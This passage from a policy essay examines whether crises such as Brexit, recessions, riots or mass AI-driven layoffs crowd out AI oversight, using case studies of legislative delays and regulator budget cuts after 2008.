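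The LSE GV314 Group used a different count, in which the number of instruments rose from 1,243 in 2016 to 1,410 in 2019. The group thought this suggested that the government still had plenty of room for other work. But 528 of the 2019 instruments had "EU Exit" in their titles, leaving 882 on all other subjects, 29 percent fewer than the 2016 total. The policy of cutting regulation may also explain some of this drop.

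Work to put EU directives into effect held up better than other work. The law required British officials to do it until Britain left the EU, and Bevan and Greene found that instruments implementing directives made up a growing share of all instruments, with peaks in 2011, 2018 and 2019. Work that the law requires seems more likely to continue through a crisis than work that ministers can postpone. This suggests that an AI testing body with a legal duty to test would hold up better than one that relies on a minister's support.

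#### How much was Brexit to blame?

The best-known reform delayed by Brexit is that of social care for older people. The government had promised to publish its proposals in autumn 2017, then repeatedly postponed them. In *Domestic policy delays are a Brexit issue*, Andrews blamed politicians' limited energy as much as any shortage of officials or parliamentary time. Reform required telling voters who would pay, but the prime minister, Theresa May, was using all her authority on Brexit. She had also lost her majority in the 2017 election. Andrews told the journalist Rob Mudge that a minority government and a divided cabinet had held back domestic policy since then.

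But prime ministers avoided reforming social care both before and after the referendum. In the Institute for Government's *Brexit at 10* (2026), Giles Wilkes, a former adviser to May, wrote that neither belonging to the EU nor leaving it explained why they kept postponing it. Wilkes still thought Britain had wasted a decade in which it could have made progress at home. A crisis can give politicians a respectable reason to avoid something they didn't want to do anyway, and from outside this looks the same as crowding out.

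The effects on staff lasted longer than the emergency. Hannah Keenan, who joined the civil service in 2015, wrote in the same collection that her generation of officials had learned to set up teams quickly and work around slow procedures. This helped when the pandemic came. But many never learned to develop policy over several years, because their managers were not doing it either, and some now run large teams. They tend to turn to daily meetings, taskforces and emergency laws. An oversight body that recruited from this generation might respond well to an AI incident but be poor at writing the testing rules that could have prevented it.

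Brexit is an imperfect guide to turmoil caused by AI. It was a legal task with fixed deadlines that the government had set for itself, and it produced large marches but little violence. But the amount of work could be similar. If millions of people lost their jobs within a year or two, almost every department would again have new laws to write and new systems to build, and voters and ministers would probably disagree about what to do.

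### The bank rescue of 2008 and Chile's protests of 2019

A severe crisis does not always occupy the whole government. In October 2008 the British banking system came close to collapse. A small group of officials at the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator worked out a rescue with a few outside bankers, and on 13 October the government announced it would put £37 billion into three large banks. Three days later Ed Miliband, the climate secretary, said the government would raise the cut in emissions that its climate bill required by 2050 from 60 percent to 80 percent. The bill became law in November.

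The bill made a major change in a field unrelated to banking. It had been before Parliament for almost a year and most parties supported it, so it needed little more from the prime minister. The bank rescue also required skills that most civil servants lacked, so moving officials from the climate department would not have helped. Brexit, by contrast, needed lawyers and policy staff, which every department employs. The recession that followed the banking crisis lasted much longer than the rescue and affected government as a whole far more.

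Neither case involved much violence. Chile in 2019 is a better example of unrest itself. On 18 October, protests against a 30-peso rise in Santiago's metro fares turned into riots, and President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency and sent soldiers into the streets. On 30 October he cancelled two international meetings that Chile was about to host, a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November and the United Nations climate conference in December. He said the government had to concentrate on restoring order and answering the protesters' demands. Spain took over the climate conference, which opened in Madrid on the planned date with Chile still presiding. The Asia-Pacific leaders did not hold their summit that year.

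Politicians acted very quickly on issues related to the protests. Within days, Piñera offered a 20 percent increase in the basic pension. Within a month, most parties in Congress agreed to hold a referendum on replacing the constitution, which dated from the military dictatorship. They set it for April 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until October.

As in the European findings, matters close to the crisis in Chile changed drastically while remote ones were postponed. But this is thin evidence. A president might cancel a summit because the capital is unsafe for foreign leaders, even if there is plenty of time to prepare. Two cancelled meetings are also no evidence of what happened to the everyday work of Chile's regulators, which would be a closer parallel to AI oversight. Moreover, not every policy that a government drops during unrest has been crowded out. The French government abandoned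 a planned rise in fuel tax during the yellow vest protests of 2018 because this was the protesters' original demand.

### Governments whose agendas barely moved

Some research finds much less disruption. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces a study by Spaitzman and Gilad of more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings. Prime ministers rarely made last-minute changes to the agenda, even during three national crises. Israeli governments are coalitions whose parties negotiate over what the cabinet will discuss, so a prime minister who dropped a partner's item to make room for the emergency could endanger the government.

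This is an exception to the idea that leaders drop other issues in a crisis, and it suggests that an issue is more likely to stay on the agenda if a party in government has bargained for it. It does not show that the other items were properly discussed, because a cabinet can keep 12 items on its agenda and spend nearly the whole meeting on one of them.

Other studies in the collection also suggest that crises can affect policy in different ways. In one study of 80 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, policy changed in similar bursts in federal and centralised states, whether or not many parties shared power. The emergency seems to have overridden obstacles that normally slow governments down. The eurozone debt crisis led to cuts in European budgets, while the pandemic led to new spending.

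Baumgartner's general view raises a different problem for premise 2. He thinks leaders neglect most issues all the time, because somebody is always in crisis. If he is right, a new emergency mainly harms issues that were about to get a leader's attention. Turmoil would then disrupt AI legislation less in a country where no AI law was likely to pass anyway than in one where a bill was a few months from a vote.

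### Which crises crowd out most

How much a crisis crowds out other issues depends on its subject. *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) examined the yearly speeches in which the governments of Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States announce their plans. When the economy, defence, foreign affairs or the running of government itself took up more of a speech, the rest of it covered a narrower range of issues. The researchers had expected law and order to have the same effect, but did not report strong evidence that it did. This is a reason to worry more about an economic collapse than about the disorder that might come with it, although speeches about crime in ordinary years are a poor guide to what happens during a month of riots.

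Duration probably matters at least as much. Riots can take up all of a president's time, but usually only for weeks, and police and soldiers do most of the work. Brexit went on for years and used the lawyers, policy officials and parliamentary time that every other reform depended on. It also split the governing party, leaving ministers little authority to do anything difficult. In the LSE survey, 49 percent of respondents said uncertainty over Brexit was the main obstacle to getting the government to listen, and another 41 percent chose either the lack of a majority or disagreement within the government. Only 11 percent chose austerity.

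The crises most likely to crowd out AI oversight are long economic ones that need new laws from many departments and divide the government. Mass job losses over a year or two could meet all of these conditions, even if nobody rioted. An oversight body might lose a few meetings with its minister during a month of riots, but several years of emergency legislation could take up the lawyers and parliamentary time it needed to get legal powers at all.

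## When the crisis is about AI itself

The recessions, Brexit and Chile's riots crowded out issues that had little to do with them. Turmoil caused by AI would probably put AI on the agenda. This is the best reason to doubt premise 5, that AI oversight is among the issues that get crowded out. But alarm about a problem does not always lead to action, and any action taken may not cover frontier models.

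### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s by studying disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. The event has to do harm, and people have to connect it with something the government could fix. The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills before it passed the Oil Pollution Act, 17 months after the wreck.

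AI could cause events of this kind, but job losses may not qualify. A hiring freeze is too gradual, and if mass layoffs came during a recession, many people would blame the recession. An attack with an AI-designed virus would directly implicate frontier models. In Barak's scenario, such an attack leads to a rushed ban.

### How concern can rise while policy falls

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, used a mathematical model to explain why a country might worry more about climate change after a disaster and yet do less to prevent it. In the model, a government that wants to win re-election divides what the country produces between consumption, rebuilding and mitigation, which here means policies that make future climate disasters less likely. A disaster affects mitigation in two ways:

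- Through the signal channel, it raises demand. Voters treat a vivid disaster as stronger evidence about the future than it is, so they expect more disasters and value prevention more.
- Through the output channel, it uses up resources. The disaster has destroyed part of the country's output, and rebuilding competes with mitigation for the rest.

In the simplest version of the model, a disaster reduces mitigation if

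γδK₀ > βακθψ

The left side, the output channel, is the damage (δ) times the capital exposed to it (K₀) times how quickly further losses become more painful (γ). The right side, the signal channel, increases with how much the government cares about the future (β), how well mitigation works (α), how much the climate hazard affects the chance of a disaster (κ), how much voters overreact (θ), and how much one disaster raises the chance of others (ψ).

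Damage appears only on the left-hand side, so worse disasters are more likely to reduce mitigation. The disasters that alarm people most may be the least likely to produce the policy they want, which Galanis and colleagues called their sharpest prediction.

The revised version, *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (2026), softened this claim three months later. It renames the two channels, drops the simple formula, and accounts for the fact that if disasters are twice as destructive, the next one is also about twice as worth preventing. These effects roughly cancel out, so severity alone does not determine whether mitigation rises or falls. Very severe disasters could still reduce mitigation, because each further loss of income hurts more than the last, while extra fear may add less and less to the case for prevention. But this holds only under fairly narrow assumptions, and the paper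 leaves open how the government's other adjustments would change it. The model therefore still supports the idea that concern and policy can move in opposite directions, but no longer that a worse crisis generally means less prevention.

The output channel would also work differently for AI. A storm destroys buildings, but a company that replaces its staff with AI may produce more. An AI jobs crisis would mainly use up the time of ministers, lawyers and legislators. Galanis and colleagues discuss this shortage of time only informally. They suggest that a disaster puts a government into a "crisis mode" in which rebuilding displaces long-term planning even when there is enough money.

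### The storms of 1990

Eight major storms hit Western Europe in about five weeks in early 1990. Galanis and colleagues counted climate-related disasters in each country from 1980 to 2020 and treated a year as exceptional if its count was at least four standard deviations above the country's average (a standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies). The only cases early enough to study were Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in 1990.

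They compared these four with 12 other Western European countries. Neither group passed a climate mitigation law in the 1980s. From 1990 to 2000, the four averaged 0.3 fewer laws than the others, a large gap given that the average country had only about 0.3. The four passed none until 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol.

Luxembourg was the only country in the comparison that did not pass mitigation laws more often in the two decades after the storms than in the 1980s, even though its storm damage and rise in public concern fit the theory best. The damage came to about 3 percent of GDP, and the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30 percentage points between 1989 and 1991.

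Galanis and colleagues present the storms as an illustration to motivate their model, not a test of it, because 16 countries are too few for firm conclusions about cause. They also acknowledge in the July version that the link between damage and rising concern depends on Luxembourg. The gap in laws is sensitive to the threshold. It is slightly larger at five standard deviations, which leaves only Finland and Luxembourg. It disappears, and the estimate changes sign, when the threshold is lowered to three, which brings in countries such as Belgium and Ireland.

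Galanis and colleagues take this to mean that only very strong shocks hold back legislation, but the threshold measures how unusual a year was for a particular country, not how bad it was. Finland qualified with two disasters, while Belgium did not qualify with six. The count of laws is also doubtful, because it shows no mitigation law in Finland or Denmark before 1997, although Finland introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990 and Denmark introduced one in 1992.

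The storms are therefore weak evidence that a severe shock reduces prevention, but there is better evidence that shocks often fail to increase it. Galanis and colleagues cite several studies that found little or no effect of extreme weather on climate policy, although one found that unusual local weather made members of the US Congress more likely to vote for environmental measures. Another study compared 15 places that had suffered extreme weather. Where local policy changed, the changes were mostly meant to help people cope with such weather, and hardly anyone proposed cutting emissions. The equivalent after mass layoffs would be to help the unemployed without adding oversight of frontier AI.

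Storms may also be a poor guide to AI because they are natural disasters. According to Galanis and colleagues, Birkland found that governments learn less reliably from natural disasters than from man-made ones. An AI crisis would be man-made, and the public could name the companies responsible.

### Competition for public concern

A second crisis can also weaken demand for prevention. King's College London's *Short-term priorities can 'crowd out' support for climate policies* (2024) describes an experiment by Julian Limberg, Philipp Genschel and Laura Seelkopf with 21,000 people in 17 European countries. Without any prompt, about 28 percent supported taxes on fossil fuels. Support was about 40 percent among people who had first read a short statement about the climate crisis, but only about 30 percent when the statement also mentioned COVID-19 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A reminder that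 the worst effects of climate change might be far off lowered support by just three points, so distraction seems to have mattered more than short-sightedness.

The experiment measured answers to a survey question moments after a prompt, and real opinions may be harder to shift. It also paired climate change with unrelated crises. Unemployment caused by AI might remind people of other dangers from AI, or it might make those dangers seem remote, as the pandemic made climate change seem.

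### A toy example

Some invented numbers show how rising concern and shrinking resources combine. A government has 100 units of effort, and a crisis takes R of them. The government divides the rest between AI oversight, to which voters give a weight of b, and everything else, which has a weight of 1. Oversight then gets

(100 − R) × b / (1 + b)

| Situation | R | b | Oversight gets | b needed to keep 20 |
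|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 0 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Moderate crisis | 20 | 0.4 | 23 | 0.33 |
| Severe crisis | 60 | 0.6 | 15 | 1 |

The moderate crisis helps oversight. In the severe one, oversight falls from 20 units of effort to 15, even though voters give it more than twice its usual weight. They would have to give it four times its usual weight to keep it at 20. If the crisis took 80 units, no weight would be high enough, because only 20 would be left for oversight and everything else combined.

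The example assumes that none of the emergency effort goes to oversight. If the government used 5 of the 60 emergency units to test and monitor frontier models, oversight would be back at 20. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the government counts oversight as part of the emergency.

### Jobs policy and frontier safety policy

AI jobs policy includes unemployment benefits, retraining, rules about layoffs and taxes on automation. Frontier safety policy includes tests of the most capable models, mandatory incident reporting by developers, and powers to stop a release. An AI jobs crisis is closely related to jobs policy but may have little to do with frontier safety. Different officials handle the two, so a large new programme at the labour ministry might not add any staff to the testing institute.

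Protecting jobs and overseeing frontier AI can overlap. Delaying more capable models would protect some jobs for a while, and an agency that parliament set up in response to anger over layoffs could also test models for dangerous abilities. Supporters of frontier oversight could present it as a way to bring AI companies under control, much as Schröder presented his benefit reforms as a way out of a slump. But somebody has to persuade people that the two goals are connected.

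### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 are a partial test of where public anger goes. Hostility to AI was high, but AI had not caused mass unrest that the government had to handle. In the toy example, b could rise while AI added little to R, so conditions for oversight were better than they would be in a severe AI crisis.

Much of the hostility was towards data centres. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and that Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In exit polls, large majorities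 of voters opposed building a data centre in their own community (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

However, few people chose a candidate because of AI. In a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, 1 percent said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the economy was voters' main concern in NBC's exit polls. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters seem to favour restrictions on AI without making them a priority.

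Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records that favoured faster AI adoption, but this means little without knowing how many winning Republicans had similar records. More usefully, it found that the two parties' lawmakers had similar positions on average on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. Because frontier safety had not become a party issue, agreement should be easier, but neither party had much to gain from campaigning on it.

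The ballot measures were about land and buildings, so a vote against a data centre does not get an AI model tested. AI development could slow if enough places refused data centres, though companies can build elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, admitted that there was no robust set of policy answers on jobs yet. At the same event, Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, tried to turn the backlash into frontier oversight by arguing for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before deployment.

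### What held up AI laws in 2025 and 2026

#### Congress and the states

Congress was not short of interest in AI. By September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Several proposals dealt directly with frontier models:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would make four leading developers undergo audits twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the details).
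- In July, Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described another House bill as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

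These proposals are good evidence that trouble over AI puts frontier oversight on the agenda. The backlash's role in prompting them is harder to judge, because the shutdown of two leading models in June had also shown that the government lacked suitable powers.

Crowding out is a poor explanation for these proposals' difficulties, because legislators were paying plenty of attention to AI. The June draft ran into a dispute over whether federal law should replace state law. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

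Both lobbying and ideology kept that dispute going. Many AI companies want a single national rule, and many Republicans oppose strict regulation on principle. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Most Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But the groups could still have influenced the three proposals, which all came before the vote.

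States had already passed frontier AI laws without a crisis. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September, California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York enacted a similar law in December. That same month, President Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court, as a matter of policy rather than in response to unrest.

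#### Britain

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, mentioned this aim but included no AI bill. Riots broke out in England on 30 July, too late to explain the omission. In 2025 ministers held the bill back, reportedly to align with the Trump administration. They then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, a subject of dispute between artists and AI companies. More than two years after the speech, the government had not introduced the bill.

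Diplomacy and the hope of attracting investment explain most of this delay. But the copyright dispute is also a small example of one AI issue delaying another. Copyright had famous supporters and a powerful industry on each side, while frontier testing had far fewer supporters. An AI jobs crisis could delay frontier legislation in the same way if ministers insisted on settling everything in a single bill.

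#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with different starting dates for different rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did so because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission wanted to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive. Unrest did not contribute to the proposal.

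The safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models had already taken effect on schedule in August 2025, so the proposed delay didn't affect them. It applied instead to rules much closer to people's jobs, whereas an AI jobs crisis would probably have the opposite effect. Lobbying may help explain this, since far more European companies use AI to choose staff than build frontier models.

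## Budget cuts and regulators after the 2008 financial crisis

A crisis can also weaken oversight by leaving less money for regulators. A regulator may stay on the government's agenda, and even gain new duties, while losing staff. This happened to several British regulators in the decade after 2008, and to a lesser extent to one American regulator.

### How a recession reaches a regulator

When an economy shrinks, tax income falls and the cost of unemployment benefits rises. Governments usually borrow the difference for a year or two and then look for savings. Britain's deficit reached about 10 percent of GDP in 2009–10. The government elected in 2010 protected health spending and cut departmental budgets by an average of 19 percent over four years. But government funding for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, was to fall 35 percent by 2015, according to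 Personnel Today's *Unions slam 35% cut to HSE budget*.

A safety regulator's budget is harder to defend than a hospital's, because patients notice when a hospital loses staff but nobody notices an explosion that an inspector prevented. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jane Lassey, the HSE's director of regulation, told MPs that much of the HSE's work never shows up in figures for fatal accidents, because its job at chemical plants and oil rigs is to make sure that no major accident happens. An AI testing institute would have the same trouble defending its budget, because nobody would hear about the attacks it prevented.

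### The Health and Safety Executive

The UK government's *Public Bodies review of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE)* (2023) reports the HSE's funding for its core work. The figures below are in millions of pounds, are not adjusted for inflation, and exclude money for new duties.

| Year | From government | Fees and other income |
|---|---|---|
| 2010/11 | 203 | 65 |
| 2014/15 | 138 | 81 |
| 2018/19 | 126 | 91 |
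| 2020/21 | 133 | 77 |
| 2022/23 | 131 | 97 |

The government's contribution to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) fell by £72 million, and other income replaced less than half of that. *HSE under pressure* (2023), a report by the inspectors' union Prospect, puts the loss of government funding at 43 percent after inflation between 2009–10 and 2021–22. Meanwhile, the HSE became responsible for regulating chemicals after Brexit and for the safety of tall buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire.

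Some of the savings did little harm, such as the HSE giving up 63 percent of its office space. But the HSE also put off new technology, as its chairman, Martin Temple, told MPs in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Three years later, inspectors still relied on a computer system that was more than 20 years old and, according to the government's review, unreliable.

The official count of inspectors makes the cuts look larger than they were. It fell from 1,495 in 2009/10 to 978 in 2017/18, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament, but nuclear inspectors were no longer counted after they moved to a separate body partway through this period. Prospect's estimates, which seem to account for this move, show a fall of 18 percent between 2010 and 2022.

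Between 2013 and 2022, the two divisions that inspect factories and building sites shrank from 378 qualified inspectors and 41 trainees to about 200 and 113. The total fell by a quarter, but the number of qualified inspectors fell by almost half, though perhaps 50 of those lost had moved to policy work or to the new building regulator. Those who remained also had far more teaching to do, because there were fewer than two of them for each trainee, down from about nine.

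The HSE carried out more than 25,000 inspections a year before 2010 and about 17,000 by 2022. Budget cuts don't explain the whole drop. The total had been above 41,000 in 2006–07, before the crash, and in 2011 ministers told the HSE to make a third fewer unprompted inspections because they thought many workplaces were low-risk. But Prospect describes clear signs of strain. In 2021–22 the HSE reached 16,874 inspections only by pausing almost all other work for three months. Managers also told staff to stop investigating accidents in which nobody had died, unless a head of operations approved. The HSE had a target of finishing 90 percent of such investigations within a year, and accidents it didn't investigate didn't count against that target.

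It is hard to say whether the cuts caused any deaths. Deaths at work had fallen for decades, then levelled off at around 150 a year at about the time of the cuts. Temple saw no direct link with funding. The cuts may have stopped further progress, or the easiest improvements may already have been made. Lung disease caused by dust can take decades to appear, so any effect the cuts had on it would not be fully visible yet.

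### The Environment Agency

The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, charges companies that hold permits fees to cover inspections, sampling and advice. It can't spend those fees on enforcement, such as prosecutions, so it pays for that out of a government grant.

The National Audit Office checks public spending for Parliament. Its report *Environmental compliance and enforcement* (2022) shows that the grant for environmental protection fell by 80 percent between 2010–11 and 2020–21, while fee income rose from £294 million in 2015–16 to £338 million in 2020–21. Fee-funded work held fairly steady, at about 166,000 checks and other actions in 2015 and 162,000 in 2019, before the pandemic halved it. Prosecutions of companies and other organisations fell from 495 in 2010–11 to 60 in 2019–20, and then to 17 in the first year of the pandemic.

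The grant can't be the whole reason for the fall in prosecutions, so the evidence for fees is weaker than it looks. Prosecutions had peaked at 787 in 2007–08 and were already falling. The agency came to prefer warnings and civil penalties, which it considers more effective in many cases, and courts imposed larger fines in the cases that remained. Total funding for enforcement rose from about £12 million to £17 million because the government set aside extra money for waste crime, such as illegal dumping. Funding for all other enforcement, which covers factories, fisheries and sewage overflows, fell from £11.6 million to £7 million. A government might similarly fund action against deepfakes, which voters complain about, while cutting the testing of unreleased AI models.

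Regulators also came to know less about what they oversaw. Natural England, the wildlife agency, used to assess each protected site every six years. It dropped that schedule partly because it had too few staff, and it could not tell auditors how far behind it had fallen. The effects have lasted. The National Audit Office's *Environmental regulation* (2026) cites reviews which found that what the two agencies examine may depend more on a shortage of resources than on risk. The report also found that earlier decisions to cut local officers and some kinds of inspection did not always account for the cost of cleaning up afterwards.

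### New duties for an American regulator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had a different experience, because it regulated part of the industry that had caused the crisis. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put the CFTC in charge of most of the swaps market. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Some types had helped bring down the insurer AIG in 2008.

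CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said in *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler on Fiscal Year 2014 Budget Submission* (2013) that the swaps market was eight times the size of the futures market the agency already oversaw. The futures market had grown fivefold in 20 years, while the CFTC's staff had grown by 7 percent. By April 2013 the agency had finished 80 percent of the swaps rules the act required, Gensler reported in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler before the U.S. House Appropriations Subcommittee* (2013). Applying them was harder. One limited examination of a large brokerage took three to five people about six months, and CFTC staff completed around 20 direct examinations a year. At that rate, losing ten examiners would mean about five fewer examinations a year.

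Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how much money the CFTC needed, and its budget stayed at $205 million from 2012, according to Roll Call's *Futures Trading Regulators Planned for the Future* (2013). In March 2013, automatic cuts took effect across the federal government. Congress had designed them to force itself to agree on a budget, but it failed to agree. The cuts cost the CFTC about $10 million. The agency avoided putting staff on unpaid leave, partly because it had let its workforce shrink by 4 or 5 percent in preparation. But Financial Advisor's *Gensler* reported that it was shelving enforcement cases for lack of money.

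Some people disputed that the CFTC was short of money. Robert Aderholt, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, pointed out at a hearing that its funding had risen 85 percent since the financial crisis. He also doubted that it needed many more people when most trading was electronic (FindKnowDo, *CFTC Chairman Gensler and Commissioner O'Malia Disagree in Testimony on Budget*). The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, noted that the industry's own regulator had spent more than $48 million in 2012 on registering and monitoring firms.

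Aderholt and Gensler could both be right, because Congress had increased the CFTC's duties faster than its budget. The HSE and the Environment Agency had nothing to do with the banking crash and lost funding, whereas the CFTC got a larger budget, much greater powers and a workload that outgrew both. An AI crisis might well affect an AI oversight body the way the crash affected the CFTC.

All three regulators kept their main legal powers. Legislators have to vote to repeal a power and defend that vote, but a post can stay vacant for years without anyone deciding to abolish it. A country could therefore keep a strict law on frontier AI but have hardly any staff who can tell whether a developer's safety tests are any good.

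### Taxes or industry fees

One way to protect a regulator from budget cuts is to charge the companies it regulates. The HSE began doing this in October 2012, partly to make up for its smaller grant. A company that seriously breaks safety law now pays for the time inspectors spend on its case. The HSE had forecast £39 million a year from this charge, but the most it received in any of the first seven years was £15.1 million, according to its chief executive (Albon, 2020, *Further information following the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) evidence session*).

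Albon thought the charge had, if anything, made inspectors more cautious, although critics had feared it would lead them to try to raise money. Because inspectors knew that a company would get the bill, they seem to have avoided spending longer than necessary and to have called in the HSE's own scientists less often than planned. The forecast had also overestimated how much of their work would uncover a serious breach.

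Fees can fall in a crisis too. The HSE's income from fees and other sources dropped by £18 million in 2020/21, when Covid restrictions limited its work, while the government's contribution rose by £5 million. And fees protect a regulator only if it is allowed to keep and spend them. In 2015/16 the HSE had to hand £3.7 million to the Treasury because its receipts from the new charge exceeded an agreed limit. In the United States, fees on share trading cover the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Congress still decides how much the agency can spend, and the automatic cuts of 2013 applied to it.

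A more serious objection is that a regulator may go easy on the companies that pay for it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator, relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could switch to another regulator by changing their charter. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's income. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified serious problems with the bank's mortgages year after year and done little about them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and the Dodd-Frank Act later abolished the office.

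This risk would be greater for an overseer of frontier AI, because a handful of developers would pay nearly all its fees. If one of them moved abroad or stopped training new models, the overseer might lose a fifth of its budget. A levy fixed in law, which developers had to pay regardless of test results, would reduce the risk. A tax-funded overseer wouldn't be independent either, because its budget would depend on ministers, who may be seeking investment from the same developers.

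### Do budget cuts cause unrest?

Budget cuts may also add to the unrest already straining a government. In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, using a count of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions based on New York Times reports. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events in years when public spending rose, and about four when it fell by at least 5 percent of GDP. Tax rises made little difference.

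Recessions might cause both the cuts and the unrest, but the link remained when Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and, from 1970, unemployment. Their estimates suggest that the cuts matter more than the recession. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2 percent, increasing the cuts from 1 to 10 percent of GDP would raise the expected number of events a year from 0.11 to 0.72. If the cuts stayed at 1 percent but the economy shrank by 10 percent, the number would be only 0.27.

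Ponticelli and Voth then tried to isolate cause and effect by using neighbouring countries' earlier budgets. Governments tend to copy their neighbours, so a country may cut spending partly because others nearby did so the year before, regardless of the public mood at home. This method produced an estimate about ten times larger. For a country of 70 million, an extra cut of 2.5 percent of GDP would mean about 12 more events a year, compared with about one on the simpler estimate. They suggest that the simpler method understates the effect because politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble. That is plausible, but it may not explain the whole tenfold gap. The larger estimate is also less reliable because neighbours' budgets predict a country's own only moderately well. Both estimates suggest that cuts increase unrest, but the size of the effect is less certain.

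The link appears only in democracies in the published study, whereas the abstract of Ponticelli and Voth's 2011 draft of *Austerity and anarchy* reported broadly similar responses in democracies and autocracies. The draft also found that governments quickly reversed cuts that had led to unrest. If so, regulators have a further reason to worry. People strike over pensions and public-sector jobs, as they did in France in 1995, and a government that gives in to them still has to save money somewhere. Few people would march to defend a testing institute. (Austerity can also change how people vote, which matters more for premise 3.)

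### How far the comparison holds for AI

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was cut even though its grant in 2010/11 was only about 0.03 percent of public spending. The government asked each department for savings, and the HSE's department had to find them somewhere. AI oversight also costs so little that a finance minister would gain almost nothing by cutting it, but that may not protect it either. The small size of an oversight body does make it easy to rescue if a senior politician wants to.

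A bigger difference is timing, since the British cuts began two years after the crash and the HSE's government funding did not reach its lowest point until 2021/22. If AI went from causing mass layoffs to posing much greater dangers within two years, cuts on that schedule would come too late to have much effect. But a hiring freeze can start almost at once, and it would harm a new body that was still recruiting more than an old one with a full staff.

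#### Competition for staff

A shortage of staff may limit regulators more than a shortage of money. The National Audit Office found that higher private-sector pay was one reason the environmental regulators struggled to recruit and keep experts, and Prospect estimated that real pay had fallen by 20 to 25 percent for many HSE staff. The pay gap is far wider in AI. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, high for the civil service, but leading American developers were offering several times as much, including shares.

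Austerity tends to widen such gaps, even for a body whose own budget is safe. Britain froze most public-sector pay for two years from 2011 and then held rises to about 1 percent a year. Spending controls can also drive people away. The government's review of the HSE found that five managers hired on contract for the new building regulator had left for better contracts elsewhere after extra approval rules caused delays.

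After 2008, bank layoffs should have made it easier for regulators to hire financial experts. In an AI boom, by contrast, AI companies might be richer than ever just when the government is short of money. Mass layoffs would put many programmers out of work, but few would know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

#### Would AI raise or lower tax revenue?

A banking crash shrinks the economy, whereas AI could make it grow while people lose their jobs. The effect on tax revenue would depend on how much the economy grew and who received the income. Most governments tax work more heavily than profits. In the United States, personal income tax, most of it on wages, brings in about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate income tax roughly a tenth.

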